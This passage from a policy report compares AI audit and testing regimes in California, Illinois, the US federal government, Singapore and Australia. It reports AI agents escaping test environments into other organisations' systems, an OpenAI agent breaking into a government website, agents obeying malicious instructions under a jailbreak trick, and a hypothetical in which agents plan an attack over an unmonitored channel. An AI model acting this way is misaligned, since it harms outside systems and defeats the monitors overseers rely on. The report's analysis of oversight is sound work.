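METR reported on the agents' reasoning and messages as well as their actions, so it must have had access to internal records that outsiders normally cannot see. Because it had no legal power to demand them, it relied on OpenAI for much of the evidence, the computing and the model that helped interpret the evidence.

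None of this shows that METR was lenient, and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI. METR also used up the credits on the investigation, which made them less tempting than a cash fee of the same size. But a developer that controls how much computing power an investigator gets can also limit how much the investigator finds.

It is unclear whether an IVO could work this way under SB 813. Free credits would probably be acceptable as payment if they did not depend on the findings. Relying on the company's own model for the analysis looks more like the "operational dependence" that the agency must consider when it approves an IVO. But a strict rule against such reliance might force the IVO to use a weaker model or pay for a rival's.

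An investigation of this size costs $400,000 in computing alone, so the lower estimate for running the register, $5 million a year, would pay for about 12 of them and nothing else. To repeat some of the verifiers' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, California would need a much larger budget or a levy on developers.

### How the law measures up to CDT's concerns

CDT says a poorly designed system of outside assessment may overlook the most consequential ways that AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

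California's law is vulnerable to the first because it ties audits to compliance with state law. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but a danger that no law covers falls outside the audit. IVOs are required to have broader expertise, which could help if companies ask them to use it.

The second failure depends on who shapes the standards. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which want workable standards. It has to consult consumer groups and trade unions only "as appropriate", so rejected job applicants could easily end up with nobody to speak for them.

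On liability, the final act is much better than the early drafts, because a certificate no longer protects a developer from claims by people it injures. Keeping audit reports secret still favours companies. A vendor could advertise that a state-registered auditor had examined its hiring tool without disclosing that the report was critical. Both acts require the agency to publish a disclaimer of state endorsement, but customers may not read it.

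### Other states

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring frontier developers to buy audits. The table draws on Transparency Coalition's comparison, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and, for New York State, the essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*.

| State | Law | What it says about outside audits | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
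| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state approves and registers auditors, but companies need not hire them | Criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028; register by 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois | SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission annual compliance audits and publish summaries | Signed 6 July 2026; audits required from 1 January 2028 |
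| New York | RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but need not use any | Signed December 2025 |
| Virginia | HB 797 | A legislative commission must study and recommend a system for licensing auditors | Enacted 2026; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

The Illinois law also covers auditors' access to information and the retention of audit results. Outsiders will be able to compare its published summaries, whereas California's acts give them nothing to compare. The Illinois law creates demand for audits, but developers commission them, so auditors still have a reason to please developers.

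A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could hire an IVO that California has approved. But the Illinois audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, the same day California's agency must finish its criteria, so there may be no approved IVOs when developers choose their first auditors. A federal draft bill could also disrupt these arrangements, because it has its own version of verification and would affect state AI laws.

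## The US federal government: voluntary testing and outside audits

No federal law requires an American AI developer to let anyone test a frontier model before release. The federal government relies on agreements with developers, an executive order requesting early access to their models, and a short accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and two members of Congress have drafted a bill that would make audits compulsory under federal law.

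### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on national security risks, foreign AI systems and voluntary standards.

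Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress because no statute had created the institute, and a later secretary could close it without one. The institute also relies on developers to give it access to models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to share major new models before and after release, but no law required them to.

In autumn 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without asking anyone, but it needs OpenAI and Anthropic to keep cooperating, so it would find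 it harder to publish such a blunt report on either of them.

In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants it to have at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. The think tank was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The think tank takes the risks seriously but says officials are poorly equipped to measure how fast that research is moving. At the time, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its recent models had started a faster trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI did not yet show one. A government deciding whether to intervene needs its own staff to settle such disagreements.

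The figure seems reasonable on a rough calculation. Britain's institute has about 100 specialists. If CAISI employed as many, at an assumed $350,000 each including overheads, they would cost $35 million. That would leave $49 million for computing, secure premises and the other work the Institute for Progress proposes, such as helping to lead a consortium that builds technology to verify how developers use their chips.

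### Thirty days before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, and to give some critical infrastructure operators limited early access. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days of government access. The White House abandoned a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The order also bars federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance clearance for AI products.

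The shorter period makes a big difference to a company that releases models often. If a developer launched a major model every four months, a 90-day review would take up three-quarters of each cycle, and a 30-day review would take up a quarter. Some of that time would overlap with the company's own final tests. But testers would have only a month to find a danger, report it and persuade the developer to fix it, since they can't delay the release.

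The order divides the work between civilian and intelligence agencies. The White House science office, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others had 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring models' capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) then consults those agencies and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The commerce secretary contributes through the director of NIST, a detail missing from the first draft.

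There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which has far more experience of breaking into computer networks than NIST and can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real attacks. But the agency also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that finds security flaws. A civilian body has a weaker conflict of interest when it advises a developer to withhold such a model or remove the capability.

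The order also relies on skills the government is short of. It directs the federal personnel office to hire more cybersecurity staff through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025. By late May the Tech Force had brought in only 10 people.

### The unpublished framework

The administration kept the resulting framework for reviewing models confidential. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more.

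They accept that national security may justify withholding parts of the framework, but want the government to publish its standards, requirements and procedures. They argue that sharing these only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could help the large companies shape the rules in their favour. Congress also needs to know how the existing system works before it writes a permanent one.

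The order only lets the government make requests, but the letter says the framework gives the government power to deny or restrict public access to models. Even without that power, a company that wants federal contracts may find it hard to ignore a warning from the NSA. Because the procedure is unpublished, outsiders can't tell how much pressure officials apply.

The test questions are the easiest part of the process to defend keeping secret. If the government published them, developers could train models to pass, and attackers could learn which techniques most worry the government. These risks don't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long the review takes or what happens when the government and the developer disagree.

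### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump has adopted for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
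2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Jensen Huang signed the Accord for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the European Union's code of practice, did not sign the Accord.

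The Accord's wording on hacking followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so on this point the Accord is broader than the EU's AI Act, which may not cover a model that escapes during a test before release.

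The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

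### What an auditor would have to check

The third layer could bring auditors a lot of work, but the Accord does not specify who is qualified to do it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, complains that the Accord also leaves out what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could commission a thorough assessment and another a superficial one, and both would keep the promise. An audit firm might also assess controls that it had helped to design.

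Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and was among the certifiers in UKAS's pilot. Rules that required accreditation would probably bring the firm business. But the criticism is sound, because the definitions are plainly missing. Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain what they left out and have their work independently reviewed. Those safeguards would help the clients of Schellman's competitors as much as its own.

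The phrase "operating as intended" is another weakness. Suppose a company has an alarm that goes off when an AI agent contacts an unapproved website. During a test, several agents use an internal message board, which the alarm doesn't monitor, to plan an attack. An auditor could truthfully report that the alarm worked as intended. The audit would protect people only if the auditor also asked whether the controls are good enough, which the Accord does not require.

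The board committee receives the auditor's findings, but none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or give them to the government. Directors have access and authority that outsiders lack, but they also have a duty to a company that may lose a lot of money if it delays a release.

### The first deadlines

In early October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

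The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. SpaceX, which owns xAI, represented Musk's business. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then, each company will also announce how it plans to introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and stop the models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by that date.

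This timetable gives companies four weeks to choose an auditor, ending a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore agree a fee and scope before knowing the standards it will assess the company against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

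Still, the dates make the promise easier to check. By January, journalists and investors will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### The draft Great American AI Act

The draft bill by Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has the same date as Trump's executive order but goes much further. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that train one and have annual revenue above $50 million would have to publish a report on each new model's risks by the time they release it. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

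Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to CAISI. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The maximum penalty for breaking these transparency rules would be $1 million per violation per day.

Independent verification organisations (IVOs), a term California also uses in SB 813, would carry out the audits. CAISI would license them, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings and discipline those that broke the rules. It could also refer a developer to the Attorney General. The public would get periodic, redacted summaries of findings across all audits.

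An IVO would have a harder job than an auditor under the Accord. It would check both whether the developer complied with the Act and whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The draft defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability and size of both.

Suppose, for example, that a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 6% the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 6%, so a developer would have reason to look for an IVO that believed the lower number. The test also lets a very useful model pose a larger risk than a less useful one, even though the people at risk may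 not be the ones who benefit.

### What the draft would do to CAISI and the states

The draft would give CAISI a statutory basis and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, more than the Institute for Progress asked for, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge IVOs and the largest developers fees. It could pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which would help with recruitment, though leading AI companies pay far more.

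The section that establishes CAISI, including its power to license IVOs, would expire three years after enactment. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so CAISI might supervise audits for only two years before Congress had to renew it. Staff would hesitate to build careers on such a short mandate, and audit firms would hesitate to build businesses on it.

The other provision, on confidentiality, would bar any government from using information that a company gives CAISI, as part of CAISI's general duties, to regulate the activity the information describes. This would encourage companies to be candid, which is also an argument for keeping Britain's institute separate from a regulator. But those duties include reviewing audits and referring developers for enforcement. If the rule covered audit reports, a developer could argue that the government may not act on them.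 Congress would need to distinguish voluntary disclosures from compulsory audits more clearly.

The draft's section on "federalization" would also move regulation of AI model development from the states to Washington. Illinois's audit law and New York State's RAISE Act are the obvious candidates for displacement. New York City's law on hiring tools seems less likely to be displaced, because it regulates how employers use AI. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive incident reports, and could then sue developers that broke the federal transparency rules.

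A single national audit would spare developers several overlapping ones, and a federal body could build more expertise than any state could alone. But the states would give up working laws in exchange for a federal regime that might lose its supervisor after three years.

The June text was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comments before they introduce a bill. It had no bill number and left the committee's name blank. In December, the White House was still negotiating voluntary deadlines.

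### A clearinghouse for auditors

Neither the Accord nor a licence from CAISI would by itself stop a developer from favouring lenient auditors. To address that problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would decide which auditor examines which company. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and support them with fees from companies that opt in.

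Central payment and neutral assignment were two of the four changes in the Gujarat experiment. A clearinghouse would also need back-checks like Gujarat's, because otherwise auditors could do careless work and still be paid.

The memo proposes private auditors partly on the expectation that federal agencies will lose independence and expertise after two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The same reasoning counts against the proposal, because a president who can put pressure on an agency can also put pressure on a federal clearinghouse that decides who audits the president's allies and critics. Assigning auditors at random from a published list of accredited firms would leave less room for interference, although only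 a few firms can audit a frontier developer.

Getting developers to opt in is a bigger problem. Suppose six developers share costs of $30 million, or $5 million each. If the two with the most to hide drop out and the costs stay the same, the other four pay $7.5 million each, and the next most reluctant company has a stronger reason to leave. The scheme needs either a benefit that only members can get, such as eligibility for federal contracts, or a law that makes membership compulsory. The Accord offered an easier opportunity because its signatories had already promised to hire auditors, and the administration could have asked them to let someone else choose those auditors.

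### The Food and Drug Administration and medical AI

The government already examines one kind of AI before companies can sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk, including software that interprets scans. By July 2025 its public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

Most of these devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For example, a company that makes software for detecting bleeding in brain scans tests it on a set of scans and sends the FDA the results. FDA staff normally review that evidence without running the software themselves, but unlike CAISI, they can demand more data or refuse permission to sell the product.

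The company pays the FDA a fee ($24,335 for a standard 510(k) application in the 2025 fiscal year) but cannot choose its reviewer. For some devices, it can instead pay an FDA-accredited outside organisation to do the first review. The FDA still makes the final decision, so a lenient reviewer cannot guarantee approval. Since 2022 the FDA has also had statutory power to approve manufacturers' advance plans for updates. Britain's MHRA is still preparing guidance on such plans.

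Even a regulator with strong powers and a steady income from fees can lose capacity quickly. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed staff from the FDA's medical device centre, then asked some of them to return within days. The following month it announced that the FDA would cut about 3,500 of its roughly 20,000 jobs. It promised to spare device reviewers, but they depend on colleagues who write guidance and run the agency's computer systems.

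The FDA's method works best when a product has a stated purpose. CDT notes that how people will use AI systems in different settings is hard to predict, but the maker of the brain-scan software has to tell the FDA exactly what the software is for. A patient can upload the same scan to a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot's developer does not market it for diagnosis, the FDA may have no authority to review it, because whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do.

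## Singapore's programme to match AI testers with companies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the technology and media industries, gives companies free tools for testing AI systems, introduces them to independent testers and publishes what they learn. Singapore has no general requirement for companies to have their AI systems tested, so it leaves them to decide whether to use these tools and testers. It has developed the methods and the testers first, whereas the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire auditors before anyone had settled what the auditors should check.

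### The tools and who makes them

In 2022, IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*, the framework has eleven principles, which IMDA has matched to international frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001. The software runs statistical tests on conventional prediction models, such as those that score loan applications. A checklist covers things that software can't measure, such as whether anyone is responsible for the system.

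Chatbots need different tests because they write free text, which can be wrong in many ways. In May 2024 IMDA released Project Moonshot, open-source software for testing language models and the applications built on them. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how it works. The user picks a risk, such as leaking confidential data, and the number of prompts. Moonshot sends the prompts to the application, has a second AI model grade the replies, and turns the score into a rating from A to E.

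The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, looks after these tools. TechNode Global reported that when the foundation started in June 2023, seven "premier" members would guide its strategy: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. By 2025 the foundation had about 200 member organisations, including firms that sell testing. Technology companies know a lot about how AI fails, but they benefit from tests that their products pass easily. Because the software is open source, outsiders can at least see what it measures.

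### The 2025 pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 deployers (organisations that had put an AI application into use or were about to) with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot's main report (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes the results. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest were from eight other places, including Britain, France and the United States. The deployers came from ten industries, with several in healthcare and finance. Their applications included an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and an assistant for staff who investigate money laundering.

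The tester had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed the application. It also had to test the whole application, because a good language model can still fail if the application gives it poor instructions or out-of-date documents. Twelve of the 17 applications were for employees only, and 16 were already in use, some with a limited group, so most of these tests came after release.

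Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, breaches of their industry's rules, and harmful content. Testers used four methods, often more than one per application.

| Method | What the tester does | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invents realistic users and unusual situations | 10 |
| Tailored test data | Uses past records or questions written for this application | 9 |
| Red teaming | Tries to make the application misbehave | 7 |
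| Benchmarking | Runs a standard set of prompts | 5 |

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. Many pairs of testers and companies needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks.

### A hospital's test, from risk to result

Changi General Hospital had built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, summarises them, and recommends when each patient should have another examination. The hospital wanted to use the application widely without a person checking every summary. The main risk was a wrong fact or recommendation, which could lead to a patient being examined too late.

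AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how the consultancy SoftServe tested it. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, and its specialists worked out the correct answers. SoftServe then ran two checks:

1. It compared eight key facts in each summary, such as the number of polyps, with the specialists' answers.
2. It compared the application's recommendation with the correct one. SoftServe had also turned the medical guidelines into computer code, which could work out what a given set of facts should lead to.

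The work took around 30 hours. The scores are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the application is safe enough to use unchecked, but the hospital and SoftServe shared some findings. The application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because different facts can lead to the same advice. A test of recommendations alone would have missed those errors. Extracting one fact at a time appeared much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. Some of the faults were in the test itself, because SoftServe's code had left out a few unusual cases.

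Even a perfect score would have left a lot of doubt, because an application that makes no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen reports could still have a true error rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a hospital with 10,000 reports a year, that would mean up to 300 mistakes. A perfect score on 1,000 reports would lower the limit to 0.3%. The case study mentions 1,000 as a possible future target, but busy specialists would have to label the extra 900.

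### What the pilot taught

Several participants found it harder to choose what to test than to run the tests. Only someone who knows the work can tell the tester which errors matter most. For example, a standard measure of a summary's quality may give every fact equal weight, but a wrong polyp count can make a medical summary useless even if everything else is right.

**Finding realistic test data** was a major difficulty for 13 of the 17 deployers. Past records were scarce or needed anonymising, so many testers created their own data. At Changi Airport, the testing firm PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts, and another, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 ordinary conversations on each topic.

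To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, testers need about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI gives the figure as about 10,000, but that many prompts would have only a 63% chance of triggering the failure.

The hospital's separate check of key facts is one example of testing inside the workflow. Another is the testing of Checkmate, a service that checks suspected scams in several steps. Its tester, Advai, attacked the service more effectively once Advai knew what each step passed to the next. This kind of testing matters even more for AI agents, which may reach the right result by doing something they had no permission to do.

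Because people cannot read tens of thousands of replies, testers used AI models to grade them for at least 13 of the applications. AI graders can be wrong, and PwC, one of the testers, warned that a grader may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application. Most testers therefore compared a sample of the AI grades with human judgements.

At the airport, Guardrails AI adjusted its graders over three or four rounds until they matched criteria it had discussed with the client. Adjusting graders this way makes them more relevant, but it also lets the client influence what counts as a failure. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) notes that the industry has no accepted threshold for when a public chatbot is "sufficiently robust", so the airport judged the results of the hostile prompts by its own expectations.

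### From pilot to Sandbox

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It changes no rules, unlike the British sandboxes that would relax the law. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms. The foundation introduces deployers to testers, who do the testing and may charge for it. The deployer and tester keep the results confidential but must publish a case study of their methods and difficulties. Regulators can observe unless the participant objects. Nobody certifies the application.

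The programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation. According to The Edge Singapore, that total dates from February 2025, so it includes the pilot's 17 applications, and the Sandbox added 13 in its first ten months. The foundation's web page for participants still gives the total as 30, which is small for a scheme open to companies anywhere in the world.

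One of the 13 was a feature on the job site JobStreet that tells candidates how well they fit a vacancy. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes how the testing firm AIDX invented candidates, then changed one attribute at a time, such as race or gender, to see whether the advice changed. New York's impact ratio compares groups of real applicants, whose race employers often don't know. AIDX's method doesn't need that information and gives better evidence of what caused a difference, but it can only find biases that the tester thinks to look for. AIDX did not test for age or disability, for example.

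AIDX spent 40 working days on the test, which would cost S$40,000 at an assumed rate of S$1,000 a day. SEEK, which owns JobStreet, spent four days. SEEK ran the invented candidates through its own system and sent AIDX the output, so AIDX had to trust that the output was complete. There is no sign that anything was missing, but an auditor whose findings had legal consequences would need to run the system itself or watch someone run it.

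The pilot also informed IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide that reached version 1.0 in January after comments from more than 60 companies. The tests built into Moonshot cover four of the risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October. It has testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it saw and whether it kept to its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which also takes part in joint tests with institutes abroad, helped develop the second kit.

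Singapore is also trying to get its methods adopted abroad. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore, the government agency responsible for standards. If the standard is adopted, two testers who examine the same chatbot should get more comparable results.

### Accredited testers

On the day it released the kit for agents, IMDA announced the first five accredited testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation compares a firm's testing services with guidelines such as the starter kit and reviews the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

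The British government considered accrediting assurance firms but decided that their services varied too much. Singapore avoided this problem by accrediting each firm only for particular kinds of testing. A firm may be able to test a chatbot for data leaks but not a hiring tool for bias, and AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, made the same point. British companies that want a chatbot tested have no equivalent list of firms.

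The scheme is weaker on independence. The published criteria require a commitment to do business in Singapore but don't mention conflicts of interest or who pays the tester. The foundation also combines roles that Britain keeps more separate. It promotes the market, helps to develop the tools, introduces customers to testers and decides which testers are competent. Because it wants the market to grow, it may find it awkward to remove one of only five accredited firms.

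### Who pays for the tests

It is unclear how many companies now pay for tests without state help. Some testers worked for free in the pilot or the Sandbox, hoping to win paying customers later. In the Sandbox's 2025 terms, the foundation said it was working towards paying deployers part of the fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. This would subsidise demand, whereas Britain's innovation fund supports new methods. Deployers now choose a tester after "commercial discussions", which suggests that some pay, but the foundation does not appear to have published prices, subsidies or the number of repeat customers.

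Those figures would show whether the programme has created a market. If half of the 30 deployers had later paid full price for another test, that would be strong evidence that they found the first one useful. The foundation itself describes the supply of technical testing as "nascent".

### Finance and other sectors

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its own guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover all kinds of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms must make clear who is accountable for AI risks and manage them throughout a system's life, with more effort where the risk is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, the oversight requirements start in October 2027 and the controls over a system's life cycle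 start a year later.

MAS guidelines are not law, but a bank that ignores them can expect trouble from its supervisor. The guidelines make firms accountable for AI they buy from others, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys a loan model therefore has a reason to ask the supplier for an independent test, though Xinhua does not list hiring an outside tester among the main expectations.

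MAS also published a toolkit of practical advice and case studies in March 2026, which it developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. It still has work to do on AI agents and plans to consult on them in 2027 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

Sector rules already influence what companies test. In the pilot, Standard Chartered had PwC check whether AI-drafted emails to wealthy clients followed the rules on investment advice. AIDX based part of its JobStreet test on Singapore's fair employment guidelines. In both cases, the rules gave the tester something specific to check, which a general principle of fairness would not have done.

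### How much the results prove

Companies volunteered for the pilot and the Sandbox. A company that suspected its product was dangerous could stay out, or take part and keep a bad result private. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the pilot's results, so even they may not know how many applications did badly. The case studies are therefore useful for learning how to test AI, but they are poor evidence of how safe Singapore's AI applications are.

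Confidentiality was probably necessary at the start, because few hospitals would let a foreign consultancy look for errors in a medical application if the government were going to publish the results. The programme has also done much of what it set out to do. In about 20 months it went from a first round of tests to a published guide and accredited firms, and it has produced more practical detail on testing than Britain's programme has.

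Nobody has shown that the programme reduces harm, because there is no comparison group of similar applications that went untested. The foundation could gather some of this evidence without publishing any scores. PRISM Eval's plan for the airport chatbot was to run a first test, followed by improvements and a second test to see whether they had worked. If every tester and company pair did this and published only the change in the failure rate, outsiders could see whether companies fix the faults that testers find. Some companies would have fixed the same faults anyway, so the foundation would still need to compare them with companies on a waiting list.

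## Australia's choice to update existing laws

In 2024 the Australian government proposed compulsory safeguards, including testing, for AI in high-risk uses. In December 2025 it shelved that proposal and decided to rely on existing laws and regulators, much as Britain does. Less than a year later, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, the government promised a new regulator and compulsory duties for developers of the most capable models. The new duties would not cover ordinary uses such as hiring, which were the subject of the 2024 proposal.

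### The ten guardrails

In September 2024, Ed Husic, then the industry minister, launched a proposal for ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The Australian Government's paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), said earlier consultations had shown that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Three of the guardrails would require organisations to test their models, keep people involved in decisions and let those affected challenge the outcome (Abbott, *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, 2024). The guardrails also included conformity assessment, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

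This would have meant testing the hiring tool for problems such as bias and giving rejected applicants a way to contest the result. How much work independent auditors got would have depended on whether vendors could assess themselves, as most can in the EU.

The government considered three legal routes:

- It could amend existing laws one at a time. Parliament might write a testing duty into discrimination law and another into privacy law, for example, and each regulator would enforce its own.
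- It could pass a framework law, with one set of definitions and duties that existing regulators would apply through amended versions of their own laws.
- It could pass an AI act for the whole economy.

Amending laws one at a time suits each sector best, but it is slow and can leave some harms that no law covers. An AI act leaves fewer gaps but may duplicate duties that companies already have. A framework law is a compromise, but it still requires many amendments.

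A group of outside experts led the work on the proposal. Three were academics at ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, according to the centre's own *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). The consultation lasted only four weeks, but the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis's *Taking responsibility* (2024). The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, was broadly favourable. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), it called the paper "thoughtfully prepared" and said the paper's aim was to reduce harm without unduly limiting innovation.

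The government also released a voluntary safety standard for companies that wanted to start early. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI, reworked it into six voluntary practices, including testing and human control.

### Why the government chose existing laws

The Australian government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) quotes the ministers responsible, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, as saying that established laws would remain the "foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reports that the government gave business what it wanted by pausing work on mandatory guardrails. *Australia's AI Plan*, by the law firm Mallesons, says the guardrails will not progress, although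 the National AI Plan does not explicitly rule out an AI act.

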